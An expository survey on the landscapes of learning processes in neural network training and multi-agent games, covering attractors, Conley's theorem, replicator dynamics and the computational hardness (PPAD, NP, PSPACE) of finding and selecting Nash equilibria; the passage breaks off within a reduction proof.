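# Computing the landscape of multi-agent games and of neural network loss surfaces: hardness results and partial analyses

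## The landscape of a learning process

In a learning process, a system's settings change step by step in response to results. For example, an algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a measure of error called the loss. A group of bidders also goes through a learning process when each bidder revises their bids after seeing what the others did. Many such processes can end in more than one way, depending on where they start. The *landscape* of a learning process consists of the places where it can settle, the starting points that lead to each place, and the probability of settling there.

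The *state* of a learning process is everything about it that changes. For a network, this is the values of all its weights; for a group of players, it is the probability with which each player takes each action. The *learning dynamic* is the rule that gives the next state from the present one. In continuous time, φ(t, x) is the state that the process reaches at time t after starting at x, and running it for time s and then for time t must give the same result as running it for s + t. The rule is deterministic and has no memory. Assuming no memory rules out little, because anything a learner remembers can count as part of its state, but determinism is a simplification, since most network training draws its data in random order.

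An *attractor* is a set of states that draws in all nearby states and that the process does not leave once inside. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) formally defines it as a set that the dynamic maps onto itself and that has a neighbourhood whose states, as they evolve, have a largest distance from the set that shrinks to zero. An attractor can be a single point, a cycle or a more complicated set. Its *basin* is the set of starting points from which the process ends in it.

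A forecaster with a complete landscape and an exact starting point could predict the outcome. With only a rough idea of the start, the forecaster could give odds for each outcome. The distance from the start to the edge of its basin would show how large a disturbance it takes to change the result. The landscape can also be used to compute averages over outcomes. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, weight each outcome of a game by the volume of its basin, which assumes that all starts are equally likely. They also suggest treating the prediction as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting points and returns a distribution over outcomes. That seems the right way to read "probability" in the definition, because a basin's probability depends on how likely each start is.

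The word "landscape" has other uses. People who train networks often say "loss landscape" to mean the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. In *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) drew a map on which each point is a whole game and games with a similar structure lie close together. Versions of the war game Blotto cluster on that map even though their payoff tables range from 20 × 20 to 1000 × 1000. The map doesn't show where learners in any of these games will end up.

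In AI, researchers who study groups of agents and researchers who study training both want to forecast outcomes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat a group of adaptive agents as a dynamical system whose state is the agents' strategies. They warn that a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents, can create or destroy attractors and so shift the group's behaviour abruptly. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but they note that it can cycle when several agents with partly conflicting aims use it. They also warn of chaotic dynamics, but in February 2025 they knew of none in frontier AI systems, so this warning rested on mathematical models of learning.

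*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as open questions which attractors exist in training, whether theory can predict where a given configuration will end up, and which learning-rate schedule would tip a model towards "a basin of harmful behaviour". The institute infers that there are several attractors because runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, some memorising their data and others generalising. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because runs that differ when training stops may not have settled yet.

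### A network with a single weight

Take a network with one weight w and the loss L(w) = (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and between them it rises to 1 at w = 0. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope of the loss. With infinitely small steps, and a prime for the rate of change over time, the learning dynamic is

w′ = −dL/dw = 4w(1 − w²).

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1. It is positive between 0 and 1, so the weight rises towards 1, and negative above 1, so the weight falls towards 1. The signs reverse for negative w, so the weight moves towards −1. The attractors are therefore 1, whose basin is every w above 0, and −1, whose basin is every w below 0. A weight at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest disturbance moves it towards one of the attractors, and a starting weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being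 exactly 0.

The probability of reaching each minimum also depends on the distribution of starting points. If the start is uniform between −2 and 2, each minimum has probability one half. Changing the range to between −1 and 3 raises the probability of the minimum at 1 to three quarters, although the loss and basins are unchanged.

We can also use the loss to show that the weight must settle. Along any path, L changes at the rate −(dL/dw)², which is negative except where the slope is zero. A function of the state that falls along every path until the process settles is a *height function* (mathematicians call it a Lyapunov function). A process that has one cannot cycle, because the height would have to return to its starting value after falling.

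Real training takes finite steps, which can move the basins, so the landscape depends on the learning dynamic as well as on the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the rule becomes w → w + 0.4w(1 − w²). From w = 2, the first step goes to −0.4 and later steps gradually approach −1, whereas in continuous time w would have gone to 1.

### A coordination game

A *game* consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Under the *replicator dynamic*, which began as a model of biological populations, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. If x is the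 probability of an action, then

x′ = x · (payoff of the action − average payoff).

Suppose that members of one large population meet in random pairs and choose A or B. Two who both choose A get 2 each, two who both choose B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The state is a single number x, the share of the population that plays A. An A-player meets another A-player with probability x and so earns 2x on average, while a B-player earns 1 − x. The average over the whole population is 2x² + (1 − x)². Putting these into the replicator formula and simplifying gives

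x′ = x(1 − x)(3x − 1).

When the share of A is below one third, the last factor is negative, so A dies out. Above one third it is positive, so A takes over. Two thirds of all starting points therefore end in A. *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) gives the general formula for two strategies that are each stable once everyone plays them. If AA is the payoff to A against A, BA the payoff to B against A, and so on, the share of starting points that end in A is (AA − BA) / (AA − BA + BB − AB), which is 2/3 for the payoffs above.

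The game has three Nash equilibria: everyone plays A, everyone plays B, or one third play A and the rest play B. In the mixed equilibrium both actions earn 2/3, so nobody gains by switching, yet the replicator dynamic moves away from it after any disturbance. A list of Nash equilibria therefore gives much less information than the landscape. If starting points are uniformly distributed, the landscape gives an expected long-run payoff of (2/3) · 2 + (1/3) · 1 = 5/3, while the equilibria alone give only a range from 2/3 to 2.

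The figure of two thirds depends on there being a single population. Give the same payoffs to two separate players, each with its own probability of playing A, and the state becomes a point in a square. Panageas and Piliouras solved this case exactly, in the guise of Stag Hunt, a textbook game whose replicator paths are the same. Let p and r be the two players' probabilities of playing B. The ratio of p²(1 − p) to r²(1 − r) stays constant along every path. At the mixed equilibrium, p = r = 2/3, the ratio is 1, so every state that flows into that equilibrium must also have ratio 1. Solving for those states gives the diagonal p = r, along which paths leave the equilibrium, and the curve

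r = ½(1 − p + √(1 + 2p − 3p²)),

along which they enter it. The curve is the border between the two basins. The basin of A has area (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364, and the border itself has no area, so the mixed equilibrium has probability zero.

Exact answers of this kind soon become unavailable as the number of strategies grows. For three stable strategies, *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* uses simulations instead of a formula, starting from each of the 19,701 points on a grid with spacing 1/200. A grid with the same spacing for ten strategies would have about 10¹⁵ points.

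### Learners that circle

The one-population game also has a height function, the negative of the average payoff, because the average payoff rises along every path. Such a function is not guaranteed with several learners, because they generally pursue different payoffs and a step that helps one can undo another's progress.

Let one player choose a number x and receive xy, and let the other choose y and receive −xy. Each moves in the direction that raises its own payoff while treating the other's choice as fixed. The slope of xy as x changes is y, and the slope of −xy as y changes is −x, so the learning dynamic is

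x′ = y,  y′ = −x.

The quantity x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the distance from the origin stays constant. A path that starts at (1, 0) goes round the unit circle every 2π units of time, forever. A function that kept falling along this path would have a lower value when the path returned to (1, 0), but a function has only one value at each point. This game therefore has no height function that falls along its paths. Its only Nash equilibrium is the origin, and no path that starts elsewhere reaches it.

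*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the circling game as its minimal example, with losses in place of payoffs, which only reverses the direction of travel. It takes the matrix of how each player's slope responds to each variable and splits it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, all the players' slopes come from a single function and the game is a *potential game*. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that gradient learning in potential games has no cycles. The circling game is the opposite extreme. Its symmetric part is zero, because x's slope changes by +1 for each unit of y and y's slope changes by −1 for each unit of x. Most games have both parts, and Letcher and colleagues see no reason to expect several losses to come from a single function.

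A game without a potential may still have a height function. Adding a pull towards the centre, for example, gives x′ = y − x and y′ = −x − y. The antisymmetric part is as large as before, but x² + y² now falls along every path as the players approach the origin. Height functions are therefore more common than potentials.

### Conley's theorem

Charles Conley showed in the 1970s that every such system has a height function, provided that approximate cycles count as resting places. In two dimensions, paths cannot cross, and a process must approach a fixed point, a cycle, or a combination of them. In three or more dimensions, it can be chaotic, and topologists spent decades looking for a definition of "cycle" broad enough to cover this behavior.

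Conley's notion is *chain recurrence*. It uses routes that alternate between following the dynamic for some time and making a small jump. A state is chain recurrent if such a route leads back to it however small the permitted jumps and however long the required stretches between them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares this to an adversary who manipulates a computation's round-off errors to make it look like a cycle. Chain recurrent states fall into groups, called chain components, within which each state can reach every other by such routes. One reason to allow small jumps is that, as Biggar and Shames argue, a computer with finite precision cannot tell a true path from one with tiny jumps in it.

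For any continuous dynamic on a closed and bounded set of states, the theorem guarantees a continuous function V, with values between 0 and 1, that strictly decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent states. V is constant on each chain component, and its value can differ between components.

How much this reveals varies greatly. For the loss (w² − 1)², the chain components are the points −1, 0 and 1. For a two-player coordination game, *α-Rank* (2019), a paper on ranking competing agents, gives five points: the four corners of the square and the mixed equilibrium. Only two of the five are attractors, so Conley's resting places include the hilltops and passes that a process leaves when disturbed. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the whole space is a single component. The same is true of the circling game on any disc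 around the origin, since small jumps lead from each circle to the next. In both cases V is the same everywhere, so the theorem still holds but can't be used to predict where the process will go.

Even where V would be informative, the theorem gives no practical way to find it. The definition of chain recurrence involves jumps of every size, including arbitrarily small ones, and Biggar and Shames grant that computing the components in which a process finally comes to rest is not obviously feasible. They study the sink equilibria instead, a finite stand-in built from pure actions. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) prove that the obstacle is computational in one important case. They consider dynamics that would lead to a Nash equilibrium from every start in every game, with steps that are quick to compute and a height function that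 certifies progress. Nobody knows of such a dynamic. If one exists, its height function cannot also be quick to compute unless PPAD and CLS, two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

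## What makes a computation intractable

Computer scientists judge a method's speed by how the number of basic steps it needs on the worst input of length n grows with n. If that number stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in *polynomial time* and counts as efficient. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the method takes *exponential time*. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that does a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to do that many.

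Aaronson (2011) grants in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the line between polynomial and exponential time is a crude test of efficiency. An algorithm that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such algorithms rarely turn up, though, and polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to rely on it.

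In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, such as whether a logical formula has a solution, with one question for each possible formula. A hardness proof therefore doesn't show that any particular game or network is hard.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by *reduction*. A reduction from X to Y is a quick procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y whose answer settles the original. A fast method for Y would then give a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives an example using SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula in the example has n clauses that must all hold, each offering three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". The reduction draws a triangle for each clause, labels its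 corners with the three alternatives, and joins any two corners that contradict each other, such as r and not r. The formula has a solution exactly when one can pick n corners with no two joined, because such a choice includes one corner from each triangle and no contradictions. A fast way to find large sets of unjoined points in graphs would therefore also give a fast way to solve these formulas.

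A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. An NP-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, and may be harder.

| Class | What its problems have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A polynomial-time method answers them | Do two numbers have a common factor? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does this formula have a solution? |
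| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | Is this formula true under every assignment? |
| ∃R | "Yes" means that some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities | Do these polynomials have a common zero? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, however long the work takes | Who wins from this position in Hex, on an n × n board? |
| EXP | Exponential time is enough | Who wins from this position in chess, on an n × n board? |
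| Undecidable | No method always gives the right answer, however slow | Does this program ever stop? |

P is contained in NP, NP in ∃R, ∃R in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. Most theorists believe that all five differ, but no one has proved that P differs from any of the others except EXP. A proof that a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard therefore rules out a fast method only under the unproved assumption that P differs from NP or PSPACE, respectively.

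The class ∃R, short for the existential theory of the reals, matters here because probabilities and weights are real numbers. A solution to a short list of equations can be too long to write down. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, give the example of a chain that starts at 2 and squares the previous number at each step. After 100 squarings, the number has about 10³⁰ binary digits. Nobody has found a general way to avoid such long solutions and give short, checkable proofs, so NP = ∃R remains possible but unlikely.

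Questions about where a process ends up typically fall in PSPACE, because a computer following the process needs to store only the present state and can reuse the same memory at every step. The process may still take a very long time, since a machine with B bits of memory can run for up to 2ᴮ steps before it must stop or repeat a state. Because it must eventually do one or the other, where it ends up is always decidable. Undecidability requires unlimited memory, which a mathematical model with infinitely precise states can have but a physical computer cannot.

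### Problems that always have a solution

NP-completeness does not suit the search for a Nash equilibrium, because every game has one. If SAT could be reduced to that search, each formula would become a game, and any equilibrium of the game would show whether the formula had a solution. For a formula without one, the equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that none exists. NP would then equal coNP. Goldberg (2011) notes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

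The class TFNP contains the search problems in which every instance has a solution and a computer can check a solution quickly. Theorists divide TFNP into subclasses according to the argument that guarantees a solution exists.

PPAD contains the problems that reduce to one called End of the Line. That problem has 2ⁿ numbered points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and two short programs that return the next point and the previous point. A known starting point has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other point where a path begins or ends. Another such point must exist, because the path from the start can't revisit a point without giving it an extra arrow in, so it eventually runs out of new points and must end. Following the path will find the end but can take nearly 2ⁿ steps. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing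 a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three players.

A PLS problem is defined by two programs. One computes the height of each of 2ⁿ points, and the other proposes a next point from each. The task is to find a point whose proposed next point is not lower. Repeated downhill moves must reach such a point, but this may take exponentially many moves.

CLS is a continuous version of PLS, in which the points fill a cube and both the height and the proposed move vary continuously. A solution is a point from which the move lowers the height by less than a given tolerance. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that CLS contains exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. This explains the result of Biggar and colleagues on learning dynamics that always lead to a Nash equilibrium. If such dynamics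 had a quickly computable height function, finding an equilibrium would be a CLS problem. Every PPAD problem reduces to finding an equilibrium, so all of PPAD would then belong to CLS too.

A PPAD-hardness proof is weaker evidence of difficulty than an NP-hardness proof, because PPAD problems could all be easy even if P ≠ NP. Goldberg concedes this and adds that only a handful of problems are PPAD-complete, while thousands are NP-complete. He still expects PPAD-complete problems to be hard, mainly because End of the Line allows arbitrary programs, which seem hard to analyse. Cryptography gives another reason to expect difficulty. If programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from, then CLS is hard, and so are PPAD and PLS, which both contain it.

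### The length of the input

All these definitions measure time against the length of the input, so a problem's class can depend on how the input is written. If a game of n players with two actions each is written as an explicit table, the table lists n payoffs for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions, or n·2ⁿ payoffs in total. For n = 30 that is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ numbers, which take up about 260 gigabytes at eight bytes each. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input length would count as polynomial but would need about 10²¹ steps. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) points out that any algorithm that has to read the whole table takes time exponential in the number of players.

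A succinct game can be described without a full table of payoffs. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) defines it as a game whose description has length polynomial in the numbers of players and actions, and whose payoffs can each be computed from that description in polynomial time. For example, suppose 30 drivers each choose one of two roads, and a driver's delay depends only on the road and how many drivers take it. Sixty numbers, one for each road and each possible count, describe the whole game.

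A problem can be solvable in polynomial time for games given as explicit payoff tables and NP-hard for games given succinctly, because we measure running time against the length of the input, and a succinct description is much shorter than the table. For two players the table is usually manageable, since even with 1,000 actions each it has only two million payoffs. For dozens of players the table is too large to write out, so the succinct description is the one that matters in practice.

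### Five questions about resting places

Five questions about the states where a process can settle can differ enormously in difficulty, though people often conflate them. They are whether a given state is one of these, how to find one, which is best, what the full list is, and which one the process reaches from a given start.

Extend the earlier one-weight network to n weights, and let the loss be the sum of (w² − 1)² over all of them. Checking a minimum is easy, setting every weight to 1 gives one, and all the minima tie for best with a loss of zero. With very small steps, each weight moves as it did alone, so the signs of the starting weights tell us which minimum training will reach. Yet with 100 weights there are 2¹⁰⁰ minima, so nobody could list them. (Counting solutions without listing them has its own class, #P, whose standard problem is to count the assignments that satisfy a formula.)

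In End of the Line, by contrast, checking an end takes a few calls to the two programs. Finding any end is PPAD-complete, but finding the end of the path that leaves the start is PSPACE-complete. The same gap appears in games. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved that it is PSPACE-complete to compute any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, could find.

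A process can be hard to predict even when its goal is easy to compute. Linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, can be solved in polynomial time. But Fearnley and colleagues note that the simplex method, a standard way of solving these problems, can encode any PSPACE computation in its steps. They also mention that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a point is a local minimum, although it is easy to check whether the slope there is zero. In general, no polynomial-time method finds a global minimum unless P = NP.

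### From a hardness proof to a forecast

Daskalakis and colleagues connect hardness with prediction in one line: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." They mean that players are unlikely to reach an equilibrium that computers cannot find, which makes equilibrium a doubtful prediction. It is a bigger claim that nobody can forecast what the players will do instead, and a hardness proof supports it only with these premises:

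1. The forecast requires an answer to the very problem that the proof covers, out of the five above.
2. The unproved assumption behind the proof is true.
3. The forecaster's cases are about as hard as the worst ones, and large enough for the growth in time to matter.
4. The forecaster needs as much precision as the proof assumes.
5. The forecaster has no other way to get the answer.

The unproved assumption is usually the least doubtful premise, at least when it is P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists accept. The last premise is much less secure, because a forecaster who knows the learning dynamic and the exact starting point can simulate the process. If the process settles after polynomially many steps, each quick to compute, the simulation finds the resting place in polynomial time. Predicting the resting place from a given starting point can therefore be hard only if some starting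 points take extremely long to settle. In those cases the real process won't settle within any useful time either, so its eventual resting place is the wrong thing to forecast. However, simulation requires the exact starting point, and it gives advance warning only if it runs faster than the real process.

Hard cases may also be rare. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears to be efficient in practice, despite the PSPACE result. Aaronson replies to this kind of objection that theorists now study typical cases as well, and that modern cryptography depends on NP problems that are hard on average. Computing discrete logarithms, for example, is as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. Nobody knows whether the same holds for any NP-complete problem. Cryptographers also choose their problems because they are hard, so these examples are a poor guide to the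 games that bidders play or the networks that companies train. To establish the objection, someone would have to describe a realistic distribution of games or networks and show, by proof or by tests at realistic sizes, that a method is fast on nearly all of them. Aaronson himself finds it difficult to say which instances normally arise. Anyone who wants to use hardness as an argument against forecasting would also have to describe a realistic distribution, and then prove that the problem is hard on it.

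Accepting an approximate answer helps more with some problems than with others. The hardness result of Fearnley and colleagues for gradient descent on a bounded region requires an exponentially small tolerance. With a coarser tolerance, gradient descent itself finds an acceptable point in polynomial time. Approximation helps less with equilibria. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents a proof by Aviad Rubinstein that, if End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player takes roughly n^(log n) time. For 1,000 actions, that is about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

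An approximate solution can also be far from the true one. In the one-weight network, the slope at w = 0.001 is about −0.004, so that point counts as an approximate critical point, but training from there moves w to 1. Training from −0.001, where the slope is just as small, moves w to −1. The approximation objection therefore needs evidence that a fast method reaches the required tolerance and that an answer within that tolerance identifies the right outcome.

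Finally, a coarse forecast may not need the landscape. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium, so a forecast of that payoff doesn't depend on which equilibrium the players choose. Roughgarden shows how to find the payoff in polynomial time with linear programming. Likewise, the network with 100 separate weights ends with zero loss at whichever of its 2¹⁰⁰ minima it reaches. Rough odds may also be enough, and 10,000 runs from random starts usually give the share of a common outcome to within about one percentage point, provided that the runs settle. But many games have equilibria that differ in the respect that matters, and Aaronson observes that no general principle predicts which will prevail, even when the choice is between war and peace. A forecast can therefore avoid the landscape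 only for a specific quantity, and only with either a proof that the quantity hardly varies between outcomes or enough completed runs to estimate how it varies.

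## Finding, choosing and counting the equilibria of a game

Game theorists usually predict a game's outcome by naming a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one. His proof builds a continuous function whose *fixed points*, the points it leaves unmoved, are exactly the game's equilibria. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that every continuous function from a solid cube, or any similar region without holes, to itself has a fixed point. Neither argument gives a quick way to find one. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete by converting games into fixed-point problems and fixed-point problems into games.

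### From games to fixed points

Nash's function raises the total probability of the actions that earn more than the player's average. Let x be the probability of an action, and let its gain g be the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability is

(x + g) / (1 + the sum of the gains of all the player's actions).

In the earlier two-player coordination game, each player gets 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. If each chooses A with probability 1/2, the expected payoff is 1 for A and 1/2 for B, and the average is 3/4. The gain of A is therefore 1/4, and its probability moves to (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.6. At an equilibrium, all gains are zero and the probabilities stay the same. Anywhere else, some player has a positive gain, so that player's denominator is above 1. At least one action the player already uses does no better than average,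 so its gain is zero and its probability shrinks.

One way to find a fixed point of a continuous function in two dimensions is to cut the region into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a triangle has all three colours, the function moves its corners in conflicting directions. Because the function is continuous and the triangle is tiny, the function can hardly move the corners at all, so the triangle lies near a fixed point. The search for such a triangle walks from one triangle to the next, crossing only edges with one red and one yellow end and always keeping red on the same side. Each triangle has at most one way in and one way out, so a walk that starts at the right place on the boundary can stop only at a triangle with all three colours. Finding such a triangle is therefore an End of the Line problem.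 Daskalakis and colleagues use the same construction for any fixed number of players, which puts the search for an equilibrium in PPAD.

### From fixed points to games

The reduction in the other direction turns an arbitrary End of the Line problem on 2ⁿ points into a game whose equilibria reveal an end.

The proof represents the problem inside a cube divided into 2³ᵐ small cubes, where m = n + 4. Each small cube gets one of four colours, which stand for tiny pushes along each of the three axes and backwards along all three at once. The pushes can cancel only where all four colours meet. A thin line through the cube follows the arrows from point to point. The three forward colours surround the line, and the backward colour fills the rest of the interior, so all four meet only where the line begins or stops, apart from the known start. Every fixed point therefore marks a solution. Computing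 the colour of any small cube takes only a few calls to the two End of the Line programs, so the description of the function stays short.

The next step is to compute this function with players instead of circuits. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 stores a number. To multiply the numbers a and b stored by two players, the construction adds a helper and an output player, who stores the number c. The helper earns c for playing 1 and ab for playing 0. The output player earns 1 for choosing differently from the helper and nothing for choosing the same. If c were above ab, the helper would play 1, so the output player would always play 0 and c would be 0. If c were below ab, the helper would play 0, so the output player would always play 1 and c would be 1. Both cases are contradictions because ab is between 0 and 1, so c = ab in equilibrium. If the players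 tolerate losses of up to ε, c is still within ε of ab.

Similar small games add, subtract and compare numbers. Three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube, other players compute the function at that point, and the payoffs make the first three match the result. In any equilibrium, the point is therefore a fixed point of the function. The comparison game can output anything when its two inputs are equal. No design avoids this, because a perfect comparison game could be used to build a game with no equilibrium, which Nash's theorem rules out. Daskalakis and colleagues work around the unreliable comparisons by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results.

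The resulting game has about as many players as the circuit has gates, but each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The last step replaces all the players with three "lawyers". Each lawyer represents a group of players who don't affect one another, and picks one client and one action for that client at each play. A lawyer might favour the clients with the highest payoffs, so the lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock–paper–scissors that forces them to give each client equal weight.

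Many researchers expected two-player games to be easier, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete too. The proof for three players turned out to require only sums and multiplication by constants, not the product of two stored numbers. Two players are enough for these operations, because a player's expected payoff against a single opponent is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities.

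A game with three or more players may have only equilibria that involve irrational numbers, so the PPAD result for such games concerns approximate equilibria with exponentially small error. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP, the class of problems that involve finding exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that an approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one.

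The case that PPAD is hard has also become stronger since these proofs. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites work by Nir Bitansky and colleagues that bases the hardness of PPAD on two problems from cryptography: solving linear equations that contain small errors, and speeding up a long chain of squarings.

### Approximate equilibria

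In an *ε-approximate equilibrium* of a game with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding such an equilibrium in a two-player game remains PPAD-complete when ε is 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of actions and c is any positive constant.

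Their result also bears on whether hard games are rare. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta had shown that an equilibrium of a completely random two-player game is easy to find on average. The case is different when a little random noise is added to every payoff of a hard game. If no payoff changes by more than σ, any equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original, so a fast method for noisy games would also solve the approximate problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that no such method exists unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. Under that condition, small random changes to the payoffs are not enough to make every hard game easy. Neither theorem shows whether real games resemble these hard games or random ones.

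Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that, for a fixed ε such as 0.1, takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1, a game with n = 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1 would need about 10²⁰⁷⁰ steps. Rubinstein's lower bound suggests that the log n in the exponent is unavoidable once ε is small enough.

Polynomial-time methods exist only for much larger errors. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) achieves an error of about 0.3095 for two players. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best guarantee for three players is about 1/2, and a method that turns a guarantee of α into 1/(2 − α) for one more player gives 2/3 for four players and 8/9 for ten. An error of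 1 would allow any behaviour. Deng and colleagues also explain why the guarantees weaken as players are added. They prove that if End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, then for every fixed ε below 1 the problem is intractable for some number of players. To do this, they convert a game into a new one where the average payoff is always close to 0, but every player could earn nearly 1 by deviating unless the players' strategies yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

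When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, no player can gain more than 1/2 by switching, because the coin flip already gives at least half the payoff of the better action. For games on a network, where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, Deng and colleagues report that finding strategies that lower this bound by any fixed amount is PPAD-hard.

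Approximate equilibria with errors this large are very poor forecasts of play. If the coordination payoffs above are halved, matching on A gives each player 1 and matching on B gives each 1/2. When both players choose A with the same probability, neither can gain more than 1/6 by deviating, whatever that probability is. The algorithm of Li and Li could therefore return any shared mixture, from always A to always B, and still meet its guarantee.

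These lower bounds for fixed ε assume a PPAD version of the exponential time hypothesis. The original hypothesis holds that SAT with three alternatives per clause takes exponential time. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. For *Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard interviewed the hypothesis's two originators and a prominent sceptic, who are helping to organise an independent review. Deng and colleagues note that the claimed algorithms reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which the PPAD version already permits, so the claims don't directly contradict it. A refutation of the original would still be a reason to trust the PPAD version less. The PPAD-hardness results for errors of 1/n don't depend on either hypothesis.

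OpenAI has also announced a proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even just most of the gates of an arithmetic circuit, each to within a fixed error. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

### Equilibria with a stated property

A forecaster who has found one equilibrium often wants to know whether there is another, or whether any equilibrium gives the players a decent payoff. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that many such questions are NP-hard, even in two-player games. In 2003 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm found a single construction that proves most of these questions are NP-hard.

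The construction turns a logical formula with n variables into a game in which both players have the same actions: one for each literal (a variable or its negation), one for each variable, one for each clause, and one for opting out.

| A player's action | The other player's action | The player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Any literal except its negation | 1 |
| Variable | Literal of a different variable | 2 |
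| Variable | Literal of the same variable | 2 − n |
| Clause | Literal outside the clause | 2 |
| Clause | Literal inside the clause | 2 − n |
| Opt out | Anything except opting out | 1 |
| Opt out | Opt out | 0 |
| All other cases | | −2 |

If both players opt out, each gets 0 and would get −2 by switching, so this is always an equilibrium. Suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula, and that both players choose each of its n true literals with probability 1/n. Each then earns 1. A player who switches to a clause earns 2, minus n × 1/n = 1 for every true literal in the clause. Each clause has at least one true literal, so switching to it earns at most 1 and gains nothing. If a clause had no true literal, switching to it would earn 2, and the players' choices would not be an equilibrium. They would also not be an equilibrium if a player chose the literals of some variable too rarely,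 because the other player would gain by switching to that variable.

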